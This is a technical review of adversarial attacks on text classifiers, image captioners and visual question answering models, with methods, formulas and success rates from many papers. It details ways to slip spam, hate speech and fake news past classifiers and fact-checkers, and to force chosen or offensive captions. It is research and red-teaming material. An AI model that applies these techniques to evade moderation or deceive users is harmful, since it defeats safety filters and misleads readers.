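Computers store text as code numbers, which the Unicode standard assigns. The Latin letter "a" has the number 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it has 1072. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) exploited such differences between stored and displayed text in four ways. They inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. They also added control codes that make a program display characters in a different order from the stored one, and inserted characters followed by a backspace code, which removes them from view.

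A model receives characters as code numbers, so a hidden character may split a word into pieces that rarely occurred in the training data. Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging places to insert these characters without using gradients. They kept a population of candidate placements, combined them, and retained those that hurt the model's output most. One insertion significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. The attacked models included toxic-comment classifiers, entailment classifiers and translation systems, some of them commercial products from Google and Microsoft.

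Invisible characters and look-alike letters don't change the meaning if the text really looks the same, although look-alikes can differ slightly in some fonts. They are also easier to undo than synonym substitutions. A service can strip invisible characters and map look-alikes to standard letters before classification, or render the text as an image and read it back with OCR.

### Typos against newer models

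Small classifiers are still easy to fool with misspellings. In an example from *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replacing the full stop after "those people" with the letter "g" changes BERT's answer from entailment, with 92% confidence, to neutral. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran TextBugger against two models related to BERT that sort film reviews into five grades. It succeeded on 79.1% of texts against one and 69.1% against the other, with 40 to 50 queries per text.

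Larger models are more robust to character changes. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, attacked three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A model that must answer A, B, C or D is in effect a classifier with four labels. DeepWordBug, which makes typos, generally lowered accuracy less than BAE, which replaces words. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that the way modern models split text into tokens limits the effect of typos. BAE may also have lowered accuracy more because its replacements often change a question's meaning, and perhaps its right answer.

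Two further tests gave similar results. PromptAttack, a method from 2023, has a language model edit a text in preset ways, such as adding random characters, making typos or swapping in synonyms. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tried it on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and it succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, found success rates of at most 2.80% for TextBugger and 1.97% for DeepWordBug against three modern fact-checking systems. This second result is weaker evidence because they computed the edits on a small surrogate model, and the edits may have failed because they did not transfer. None of these studies tried invisible characters.

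### When the attacker sees only the label

TextFooler and similar attacks rely on confidence scores, but many services return only a label. Replacing one word in a review usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the query.

Label-only attacks therefore start by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label flips, then bring the text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Several methods for the second step appeared between 2021 and 2023. HLA evolves a population of candidates and keeps the best. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate a direction in the space of word vectors, and HQA-Attack predicts a direction of change for each position in turn. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that such methods settle one position at a time and cannot go back, so they miss good combinations.

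Their own method tries to avoid wasting queries on poor candidates:

1. Start from the crude success, with as many original words restored as the wrong label allows.
2. Pick one of the changed positions at random and try a different synonym there.
3. Score the new version without querying the classifier. The score is a product. One factor rises with the number of times this position has figured in earlier label flips. The other combines similarity to the original, the number of words changed, grammar and fluency.
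4. Compare the score with that of the current version. Usually drop the candidate if it is worse, but keep a few such candidates by chance so that the search does not get stuck.
5. Query the classifier with the candidates that survive. If the label is still wrong, restore more original words and update the count for each position.

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT with a limit of 50 to 1,000 queries per text, depending on its length. With only 50 queries on the short review sentences of MR, the label-only attacks succeeded on 90.7% of sentences and TextFooler on 13.7%, even though TextFooler had access to the confidence scores. The label-only attacks succeeded more often because they changed many words at once. They all shared the same random start and so had the same success rate, but LBA ended with 14.0% of the words changed, compared with 21.6% to 31.0% for the four older methods. Against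 a version of GPT-4o, LBA changed 19.8% of the words in MR sentences, and the competing methods changed nearly a third.

Changing one word in seven is a lot in a twenty-word sentence. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered texts from each of two datasets, made with larger budgets. Their labels were correct in 90.6% of cases for the long IMDB reviews but only 70.4% for MR's short sentences. In the 50-query test, GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences but only 66.2% of those that LBA had altered. Some of BERT's "errors" on short sentences were therefore probably reasonable readings of text whose sentiment had changed. GPT-4o also marked only 15.5% of LBA's altered news stories as fully understandable.

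A comparison by Chen and colleagues on textual entailment shows that attacks do worse without the confidence scores. Their attacker is a small network that learns to choose replacement tokens, with the fall in BERT's confidence as its reward. It then changes at most three tokens per text.

| Test set | BERT's accuracy after RL-ATTACK | Queries | BERT's accuracy after label-only attacks | Queries |
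|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03% | 13 | 1.30% | 1,000 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.90% | 15 | 2.90% | 1,000 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 0.80% | 16 | 1.70% | 1,000 |

The 13 to 16 queries exclude those made during training. The same network without training already cut accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so training contributed less than the table might suggest. The reward formula has a term for similarity in meaning, but Chen and colleagues set its weight to zero in these experiments. They measured similarity afterwards with a sentence encoder and found averages of 0.65 to 0.73. In entailment, three unconstrained replacements in a short sentence can easily change the right answer.

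### Labels that nobody fixed in advance

A language model that sorts texts by emotion may output "happy" when the list of labels it received contains only "joy". Other classifiers attach a varying number of labels to each text. Wang and colleagues call both cases dynamic outputs. An attack that relies on one known label changing has no clear target in either case.

Their method, TDOA, groups the changeable labels into a few stable ones. The attacker queries the victim model with 50 texts and records the labels. An encoder turns each text and its labels into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into three groups, which might roughly correspond to positive, neutral and negative. The attacker then trains a small surrogate model to predict the group from the text.

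TDOA runs the rest of the attack on the surrogate. For each text, it finds the group farthest away in meaning and ranks the words by how much deleting them raises that group's probability. In the example "Mike hate this awful food", the farthest group starts with a probability of 0.06, and "hate" and "awful" rank first. TDOA replaces "hate" with "abhor", then moves on to "awful". It stops when the surrogate's label changes or when the text's similarity to the original, measured by an encoder, falls to 0.94. The attacker sends the text to the victim only after TDOA stops.

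| Victim | Dataset | Success with one query per text | Success with up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Emotion (tweets, six emotions) | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | SST5 (film reviews, five grades) | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | SST5 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

The best single-query result is 50.81%. The single query doesn't include the 50 texts that the attacker first had the victim classifier label. Labeling them adds few queries per text if the attacker has thousands of texts to attack, but many if there are only a handful.

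The definition of success matters more. For language models, Wang and colleagues count any change from the model's original label as a success. This includes a review that moves from "positive" to "very positive" and, if the definition is taken literally, a tweet that moves from "joy" to "happy", although the new labels are not necessarily wrong. For classifiers that can give a text several labels, they use a finer measure, the average share of the original labels that disappear. If a text had "joy", "surprise" and "love" and only "surprise" remains, the score is two thirds. With one query per text, TDOA scored between 29.3% and 52.9% on this measure.

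Only an encoder checked whether the altered texts kept their meaning, and it scored them highly, averaging 0.97 for the single-query attacks on the two GPT models. But similar encoders had missed many bad substitutions in the work on BERT, and a small shift in tone can change a review's correct grade on a five-grade scale, so the new grades may have been correct for some altered reviews.

### Language models that write the attack

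Sultana and colleagues had a language model write the adversarial text instead of using synonym lists. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which were given a prompt describing the task but had no special training for it. The four tasks were detecting spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and fake news. They attacked only harmful texts that the target model had classified correctly.

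In the fuller version, DyDec, one language model explains why the victim might have flagged the text, uses this explanation to write instructions for a rewrite, and carries them out. In response to a further prompt, it scores the new text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the victim still gives the right label or the score is below 6 or 7 (the threshold depends on the model), the language model uses the results to write new instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds. A simpler version, StaDec, skips the explanation and gives the same fixed feedback every time.

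| Dataset | DyDec on GPT-4o | StaDec on GPT-4o | DyDec on Llama-3-70B | StaDec on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Second spam set | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

With GPT-4o as both attacker and victim, DyDec cost 7 cents per text and StaDec 1.5 cents. The attacker does not need the same model as the victim. With GPT-4o attacking Llama-3-70B, DyDec succeeded on 47.8% to 93.1% of texts. Filters that look for unnatural wording helped little. At a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary texts, one such filter missed more than 91% of DyDec's texts on every dataset.

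These rates are far higher than those of fixed recipes, but only a language model routinely checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and the examples show that it accepted some that didn't. One offensive tweet insulted a person while scoring them out of ten. The generated instructions were to write a version without any hateful or offensive language, and the rewrite replaced the insult with "this person". A classifier that labels this version inoffensive may well be correct. In a fake-news example, the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he "supported" it, which is a different claim and needs to be checked separately.

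Sultana and colleagues inspected some of the output themselves and found hate speech and toxic comments that had become less aggressive, and fake news with invented scenarios added. Many of StaDec's successes against Llama on spam were short fragments of the original that Llama had still scored as highly similar. This explains at least part of StaDec's odd lead over DyDec there.

Spam is the most convincing case, because a spammer cares about what the recipient does and can accept different wording. One message urged the reader to call a number about a "customer service announcement". The rewrite was a polite note about a billing change that kept the same number and would serve the sender just as well. Many other rewrites, however, replaced the link or phone number with a placeholder. A spammer could put the details back, but the classifier might then label the message as spam again.

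### Rewriting claims for a fact-checker

A classifier may also be one part of a larger system. The fact-checking systems that Bethany and colleagues attacked take a claim, retrieve evidence for or against it, compare the two, and return "true" or "false". A rewrite can disrupt either the retrieval or the comparison, and the attacker cannot tell which failed.

Bethany and colleagues used 500 political statements, some true and some false, and allowed ten queries for each. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first agent's instructions based on the failed attempts. A rewrite must pass four automatic checks: two similarity scores, a GPT-4o check that the core assertion is unchanged, and a smaller model's check of grammar and readability.

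| System | How it finds evidence | Success without the second agent | Success with both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | Google search, then GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | Google search, then an open model with 72 billion weights | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | live web search | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster | word matching (an older system) | 95.0% | 97.0% |

These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 500, so they probably exclude claims that a system had misjudged from the start. Most of the success came from rewriting alone, since the second agent added only 2 to 10 percentage points. The near-total success against ClaimBuster partly reflects the scoring. ClaimBuster often returned a verdict of insufficient information for a reworded claim, and Bethany and colleagues counted that as an error. With ten attempts allowed, the other three systems also had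 ten chances to err on any claim they judged inconsistently. Each claim cost the attacker 30 to 50 cents, several times the price of a DyDec rewrite.

Three annotators judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and their judgements determined the thresholds for the two similarity scores. They agreed only moderately on whether two claims meant the same thing (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). No human raters assessed the rewrites that fooled a system.

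Such a rating would be useful because the successful rewrites may have weakened the original claims. They were longer and harder to read than the originals, and they contained more words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues class these as changes of style, but "the senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "the senator took the money" is false, so a fact-checker that accepts the first has not necessarily made a mistake. When they added a step that simplified each text before the check, success against Verifact fell from 40.3% to 20.8%. They had told the simplifier to remove both ambiguous qualifiers and complicated wording, so the test cannot separate the effect of difficult prose from that of a weaker claim.

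## Attacks on image captioning, from Show-and-Fool to universal perturbations

Shifting a photograph's pixels by a few brightness steps doesn't change what it shows, so attacks on image captioning avoid the problem of preserving the input's meaning, which complicated attacks on text. They are difficult instead because the output is a whole sentence. In 2017, Chen and colleagues built Show-and-Fool, which made a captioner describe a stop sign as a teddy bear. To their knowledge, it was the first attack on image captioning. Automatic captions help blind people use the web, so a false caption may reach a reader who cannot check it against the picture.

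### Turning a sentence into a loss

An attack on an image classifier raises the score of one wrong label. Captions cannot serve as labels because several wordings may be correct and there are too many possible captions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences, and no captioner computes a score for each.

Chen and colleagues worked with the scores of single words instead. At position $t$ of the caption, the decoder gives every word $k$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_t^{(k)}$, called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Let $S_t$ be the word that the attacker wants at position $t$. The first loss is the negative log-probability of the whole target caption $S$:

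$$-\log P(S \mid I+\delta) = -\sum_t \Big[ z_t^{(S_t)} - \log \sum_k \exp z_t^{(k)} \Big].$$

The attacker computes it by feeding the decoder the earlier words of the target caption, a practice called teacher forcing. The term for "bear" in "a brown teddy bear" therefore measures how likely "bear" is after "a brown teddy", even if the captioner would not have written those three words itself.

This loss goes on rewarding a higher probability for a word that is already the decoder's first choice. The second loss stops there. It compares the target word with its best rival and ignores any lead beyond a margin $\kappa$:

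$$\sum_t \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the margin is 1, the target word scores 2.0 and its best rival scores 3.5. The loss term is the rival's score minus the target's, or 1.5, and the attack lowers it by changing the pixels to raise the target's score or reduce the rival's. If the target's score reaches 5.0 and the rival's stays at 3.5, the difference is −1.5, but the term stops at −1. Its gradient is then zero, so later steps work on the words that do not yet lead by the margin. Once every target word leads at its own position, a captioner that always picks the highest-scoring word produces the target caption, because each correct word becomes part of the input for predicting the next.

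Either loss goes into the weighted problem from the introduction, with weight $c$ on the loss and the squared $L_2$ distance as the measure of the change. To keep pixels valid, Chen and colleagues scale them to between −1 and 1 and write the altered image as $\tanh(w + \operatorname{arctanh}(I))$. They then search over $w$, which can take any value because $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1.

### Keywords that compete for the same place

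An attacker may care only that certain words appear, such as "dog" and "cat", and leave the rest of the sentence to the captioner. For keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$, the loss takes the best position for each keyword and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_t \Big\{ \max\big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\big\} \Big\}.$$

Because there is no target sentence here to feed to the decoder, the attack starts by feeding in the caption of the unaltered photograph. After every five steps, it runs the captioner on the current image and feeds in the new caption, so the sentence gradually shifts towards the keywords.

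With two or more keywords, the loss can be small even when the caption contains only one of them. Suppose the scores for the second word of a caption are 6.0 for "dog", 5.8 for "cat", and far less for everything else. The loss term for "dog" is −0.2 and the term for "cat" is 0.2, so both are small. But only one of them can be the second word, and the caption will begin "A dog". Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision.

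They fix this with a gate. If the leading word at a position is already another keyword, the gate replaces the term there with a very large number. In the example, "dog" leads at position 2, so that position no longer counts for "cat". If the best remaining position for "cat" is position 5, where it scores 2.0 and the leading word scores 4.0, its term is now the difference, 2.0, and the attack tries to raise the score of "cat" there. An attack with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" changed the caption of a cake photograph to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

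### What Show-and-Fool achieved

Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioner with the convolutional network Inception-v3 as its encoder and a recurrent decoder. They used 1,000 random photographs from the validation set of MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with human captions. They took each target caption from the captioner's output for another random photograph, which guaranteed that the model could produce it. A captioner cannot produce a sentence structure that was absent from its training data. For whole captions, only an exact match counted as a success.

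| Attack on Show-and-Tell | Success rate | Average $L_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.21 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 |

If the images were 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size for Inception-v3, a distortion of 2.21 corresponds to a typical change of about half a brightness step per pixel value. Rounding these values to whole numbers when saving the file could therefore disturb some of the attacks. One run of 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds. The log-probability loss did just as well, with 95.4% success for whole captions and a distortion of 1.86, but Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing defended models, where gradients computed from probabilities may vanish. When the attack failed to get all three keywords into a caption, the best setting still placed about 1.6 of them on average.

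These figures are for attacks with full access to the model's weights. To test whether the attack transfers, Chen and colleagues ran the adversarial images through Show-Attend-and-Tell, whose decoder uses different parts of the image for each word. They used BLEU-4, an overlap score between 0 and 1, to compare the new captions with the target captions and with Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions for the unaltered photographs.

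| Margin $\kappa$ | Weight $c$ | $L_2$ distortion | BLEU-4 with the original caption | BLEU-4 with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.203 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.068 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.066 | 0.245 |

At the smallest distortion, the captions still resembled the originals more than the target. With larger distortions, they moved clearly towards the target. For example, an image made to yield "A black cat laying on top of a suitcase" produced "A black and white cat sitting on a bed with a bag of luggage." The two models' captions for the same unaltered photographs have a BLEU-4 of only 0.352, so a score of 0.245 is a better result than it seems. Chen and colleagues call the attack highly transferable, but the transfer was fairly easy because both captioners used Inception-v3 and were trained on MSCOCO.

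The only evidence for transfer to NeuralTalk2, a third captioner, is one sentence that reports a distortion of 38.0 and a BLEU-4 of 0.440 between "the original and transferred adversarial captions". If "original" means the captions of the unaltered photographs, the attack mostly failed, because the captions hardly changed. If it means Show-and-Tell's adversarial captions, the attack transferred better than it did to Show-Attend-and-Tell.

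### Fixing words in place, and a newer model

Show-and-Fool can force a caption to include a keyword but cannot control its position. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, let the attacker fix some words and leave blanks between them, as in "a ___ dog ___ ___ grass". The decoder needs the earlier words to score the later ones, so in principle the attacker must add up the probabilities of every way of filling the blanks. Their first method keeps only the three most likely words for each blank, and alternates between re-estimating those words and updating the image. Their second method fills each blank with the single most likely word, then increases the margin by which the fixed words outscore competing words.

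It is less clear whether attackers can force exact sentences on more recent models this way. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, caption 200 MSCOCO photographs as "A coconut." They had access to the weights and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ran 500 steps on the encoder and 500 on the full model. The model never produced the exact caption, but its output included the word "coconut" for 38 photographs.

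Arokiaraj and colleagues report that the teacher-forced loss nevertheless fell almost to zero. This can happen because the loss is computed with the target's first word supplied, and if the model never generates that word by itself, its scores for the second don't affect the caption. But the near-zero loss conflicts with another of their measurements, which put "coconut" at rank 3,488 in the vocabulary after "A" for every photograph, with or without the attack. A word at that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, which adds at least 8.2 to the loss, or 2.7 when averaged over the target's three tokens, so the loss could not have been close to zero. An identical rank for 200 different photographs also suggests a faulty measurement, perhaps one in which the image had no influence on the model. The failed attempts are still informative, but they concern one model and one phrase, and the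 explanation that the language model suppressed the attack needs better evidence.

### Attacking only the encoder

Captioners often reuse a published image encoder, so an attacker may know the encoder but not the decoder. Chen and colleagues found that attacking the encoder as an image classifier rarely produces a matching caption. They ran two standard attacks on 800 photographs, and both made Inception-v3 output the chosen label every time. They counted a caption as a match if it mentioned something related to the label, such as vegetables or food for "broccoli". The captions matched for only 22.4% of photographs under the first attack and 34.5% under the second, which had a distortion of 15.6.

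Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, point to the likely reason. The decoder does not receive the classifier's label scores. It receives the activations of an earlier, hidden layer, and an image can cross the border to another label without these activations coming to resemble those of the new class. They therefore aimed at the hidden layer itself. The attacker picks a target photograph instead of a target caption, and makes the source photograph produce similar activations:

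$$\min_\delta \;\|\phi(I_s + \delta) - \phi(I_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ gives the activations of the chosen layer, $I_s$ is the source and $I_t$ the target. If the two match closely, any decoder will write much the same caption for both. A generator network produces the perturbation. Its input is a fixed random pattern rather than the photograph, so once trained for a class of source images it can serve all of them.

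| Victim | Perturbation setting | Exact match with the target's caption | METEOR above 0.15 | $L_2$ distortion (exact matches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | smallest | 31.9% | 71.3% | 1.8 |
| Show-and-Tell | largest | 64.1% | 90.1% | 6.6 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | smallest | 39.3% | 74.6% | 4.5 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | largest | 66.7% | 95.3% | 10.7 |

METEOR is an overlap score that also gives credit for synonyms. (The paper's running text assigns the exact-match figures for Show-Attend-and-Tell to Show-and-Tell.) Aafaq and colleagues suggest that Show-Attend-and-Tell is easier to control because its decoder uses the image features at every word, while Show-and-Tell's decoder receives them only once, at the start. The attack by Xu and colleagues also succeeded more often on Show-Attend-and-Tell, with rates that Aafaq and colleagues quote as 99.56%, compared with 44.04% on Show-and-Tell.

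The approach also suits vision-language models, since many use the same published encoder, CLIP. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo through CLIP alone, without the language model's weights or any captions. Their untargeted attack runs 100 PGD steps with a budget of 2/255 or 4/255 to push the image's patch vectors as far as possible from their original direction.

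Earlier attacks had targeted CLIP's class vector, a summary of the whole image that is useful for classification, but these language models read the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues estimate that attacking the class vector disturbs the language model's input at most about a fifth as much as an equally strong attack on the patch vectors. They report a 94.5% fall in captioning performance. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets the encoder's attention. With perturbations of at most 8/255, its attack made BLIP-2, another captioning model, write unrelated descriptions.

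### When overlap scores mistake rewording for damage

An untargeted attack has no target caption to match, so these studies compare captions with reference texts. BLEU-4 is the usual starting point. Let $p_n$ be the share of the caption's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

where BP is a penalty for captions shorter than the reference.

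In an invented example, the reference caption is "a cat sits on a wooden table". The caption "there is a kitten on top of the desk" describes the same scene but gets a BLEU score of 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. "A dog sits on a wooden table" names the wrong animal but scores 0.64, because six of its seven words and most of its longer sequences match. BLEU can therefore drop after a harmless rewording and stay high after a serious error. Human captions vary in the same way. MSCOCO provides five per photograph for comparison, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

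The BLEU-4 score between Show-and-Tell's captions and Show-Attend-and-Tell's is 0.352. An attack that only replaced one model's caption with the other's would therefore lower BLEU-4, measured against the first model's caption, from 1 to about 0.35 without attacking the content.

Scores based on single words have the opposite weakness. Aafaq and colleagues ran their attack on their own plain captioner over a whole validation set. At the strongest setting, BLEU-1, which counts only single words, fell from 65.3 to 42.9 on a scale of 100. CIDEr, which gives more weight to words that are rare across captions, fell from 77.0 to 10.1. Words such as "a", "on" and "of" probably kept BLEU-1 up while the nouns changed. CIDEr is the better measure of damage here, and the 94.5% fall reported for VEAttack is a fall in CIDEr. But a vague, correct caption would also score badly on CIDEr.

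METEOR's synonym matching helps only partly. In one test by Aafaq and colleagues, the target was "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground". The captioner wrote "a dog looking around with open mouth", which scored below 0.15 and so counted as a failure, although the attack had made it mention a dog. The threshold may also accept bad matches. In the strongest transfer test of Show-and-Fool, the new captions averaged 0.11 on METEOR against the original captions, while two captioners describing the same unaltered photograph averaged 0.30. The 0.15 threshold is much closer to the 0.11 average, which came from captions that mostly no longer resembled the originals.

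### AICAttack: searching without gradients

*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) uses BLEU itself as the search objective. The attacker sees only the victim's captions, not its gradients. The attack changes 500 pixels when the victim is Show-Attend-and-Tell and 1,000 when it is BLIP, a transformer-based captioner with larger input images. Each colour value in those pixels can change by up to 50 on a 0–255 scale, so the perturbation is sparse but locally strong.

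1. Take the attention map that a captioner such as Show-Attend-and-Tell produces for each word of the caption. It shows how much each part of the image contributed to that word.
2. Add up the maps over all words and keep the half of the pixels with the highest totals as candidates.
3. Create a population of altered images, each with its own list of pixel positions and colour changes.
4. Produce new candidates by differential evolution: take one list and add half the difference between two others.
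5. Caption each new image, and keep it if the caption's BLEU score is lower than that of its predecessor. Stop after about five generations.

The attention map comes from an open model, so the attack is black-box when the victim is BLIP. When the victim is Show-Attend-and-Tell, an attacker who reads its attention has inside knowledge of the victim, unless they read it from a copy they trained separately.

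Li and colleagues claim higher success rates than earlier attacks, but they report falls in average scores and never define a success. On MSCOCO the falls were:

| Victim | Choice of pixels | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | by attention | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | at random | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| BLIP | by attention | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
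| BLIP | at random | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.062 |

Before the attack, BLEU-4 was 0.250 for Show-Attend-and-Tell and 0.266 for BLIP. The attack halved the first score and cut the second by a quarter. Choosing the pixels by attention, the central idea of the method, made almost no difference on these photographs except for BLIP's BLEU-2. It helped more on a second dataset, Flickr8k, where BLEU-4 for Show-Attend-and-Tell fell by 0.108 with attention and by 0.010 without it.

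The search keeps whichever caption scores lowest, which may be a rewording rather than an error, and the average scores don't distinguish between the two. The comparison with Show-and-Fool is also hard to believe. That attack has access to the victim model's weights and can replace a caption with an unrelated one, which should bring BLEU-4 close to zero, yet Li and colleagues report that it lowers the score by only 0.109. Their results are also inconsistent. BLEU-1 for Show-Attend-and-Tell falls by 12.7 points out of 100 in the main results but by 59 in a later experiment.

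### CaptionFool: one perturbation for every image

Show-and-Fool and AICAttack compute a new change for each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes the change only once and can then add it to any image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) created such perturbations for BLIP, with full access to the model's weights. BLIP divides a 384-by-384-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the attack changes up to seven of them, about 1.2% of the image.

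The method adapts Patch-Fool, an attack on transformer-based image classifiers. Parekh ran photographs from a set of 20 through BLIP, ranked the patches of each by the attention they received, and fixed the attack to the patches that came top most often. The pattern inside them started out random. Over 150 steps, gradient updates changed it to make BLIP more likely to write "a picture of a" followed by the target word for all the photographs at once. A second loss term drew the model's attention to the altered patches.

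Parekh tested each pattern on 50 MSCOCO photographs that had played no part in making it. Averaging the published rates for the individual words gives:

| Target words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 ordinary words | 46% | 83% | 94% |
| 11 insults | 45% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 offensive slang terms | 34% | 76% | 95% |

The averages printed in the paper are mostly higher. For insults, for example, they are 61% instead of 45% with three patches, and 96% instead of 93% with seven.

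CaptionFool's abstract refers to "arbitrary target captions", but the examples meet a weaker criterion. For the target "bottle", one photograph yielded "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which contains the target word but doesn't match the target caption. Parekh does not define success, and if containing the word is enough, these are keyword attacks. Some test photographs may also have already shown a bottle or a cake, and Parekh does not report how often BLIP used the words without the attack. Parekh describes the ordinary words, including "cake", as absent from MSCOCO's training captions. But "cake" almost certainly appears there, because Show-and-Tell, trained on MSCOCO, captioned an unaltered photograph "A cake that is sitting on a table".

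Altering seven patches out of several hundred is not directly comparable to altering every pixel by up to 16/255, because Patch-Fool does not limit how far the pixels inside a patch may move. The altered squares can therefore be clearly visible as noise. A person would still recognise the photograph but would probably notice that something was wrong with it. A variant that scatters the changes across the image looks more natural, but had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels to reach similar rates. Parekh also argues that slang captions would evade filters that match words against a list, but reports no test on an actual filter.

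## Attacks on visual question answering through the image and through the question

Visual question answering (VQA) gives an attacker a clearer target than captioning does, because the answers are short. Classic VQA models are in effect classifiers that take a photograph and a question and choose from a fixed list of answers, typically the 3,000 most frequent in their training data. But an attacker who alters the photograph may not know what people will ask about it, and each question makes some answers much harder to obtain than others.

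### Choosing the answer in advance

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked two VQA models, MCB and N2NMN, using full access to the models' weights. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, uses the same network for every question. N2NMN assembles a network from modules to suit each question, which might have made it harder to attack.

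For a photograph $x$, a question $Q$ and a target answer $y_t$, the attack looks for an altered photograph $x'$ that minimises

$$L(x', Q, y_t) + \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[y_p \neq y_t]\,\big(\tau - L(x', Q, y_p)\big) + \lambda_2 \max\{0,\; d(x', x) - B + \epsilon\}.$$

Here $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer, and $y_p$ is the model's answer at the current step. The first term falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The second falls as the current answer becomes less probable, and is zero once the model gives the target answer. The constant $\tau$ only keeps this second term from going negative. With 3,000 answers to choose from, the top answer has a probability of at least 1/3,000, so its $L$ is at most $\log 3000$, or about 8.0.

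Suppose the target answer is "blue", and the model assigns it a probability of 0.05 and its current answer, "red", a probability of 0.60. The first term is then 3.0 and the second, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, is 7.5. If the attack raises "blue" to 0.30 and lowers "red" to 0.35, the terms fall to 1.2 and 7.0. Once "blue" becomes the most probable answer, only the first term remains, and further steps raise the probability of "blue".

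The third term limits $d$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value. The limit $B$ is 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the penalty starts at 18 because $\epsilon$ is 2. Smaller changes are not penalised, whereas the weighted form that Carlini and Wagner used penalises every change according to its size. The average $d$ stayed below 10. A limit of 20 is loose, since a perturbation within the common budget of 16/255 cannot exceed 16 on this measure.

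Xu and colleagues first picked 100 photographs with questions that both models answered correctly, and chose a plausible but wrong answer for each. Their attack made both models give the chosen answer in all 100 cases, nearly always with a probability above 0.7. In a larger test, they combined 6,000 question-answer pairs with five photographs, whether or not the question suited the picture. The attack succeeded on about 95% of the combinations for each model. Carlini and Wagner's method had success rates less than one percentage point lower, but left the models less confident in the target answers.

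N2NMN's modular design gave it little protection. Attacks on it succeeded 95.3% of the time on average across the five photographs, compared with 94.9% for MCB. Xu and colleagues still call N2NMN somewhat more robust because it assigned lower probabilities to the target answers.

### What happened to the attention maps

Both models use an attention map to weight the parts of a photograph. In one photograph, both gave most weight to a stop sign before the attack. After the attack, they gave most weight to a street sign and answered that the traffic sign was a one-way sign. In another photograph, the attack moved the weight from railway tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus.

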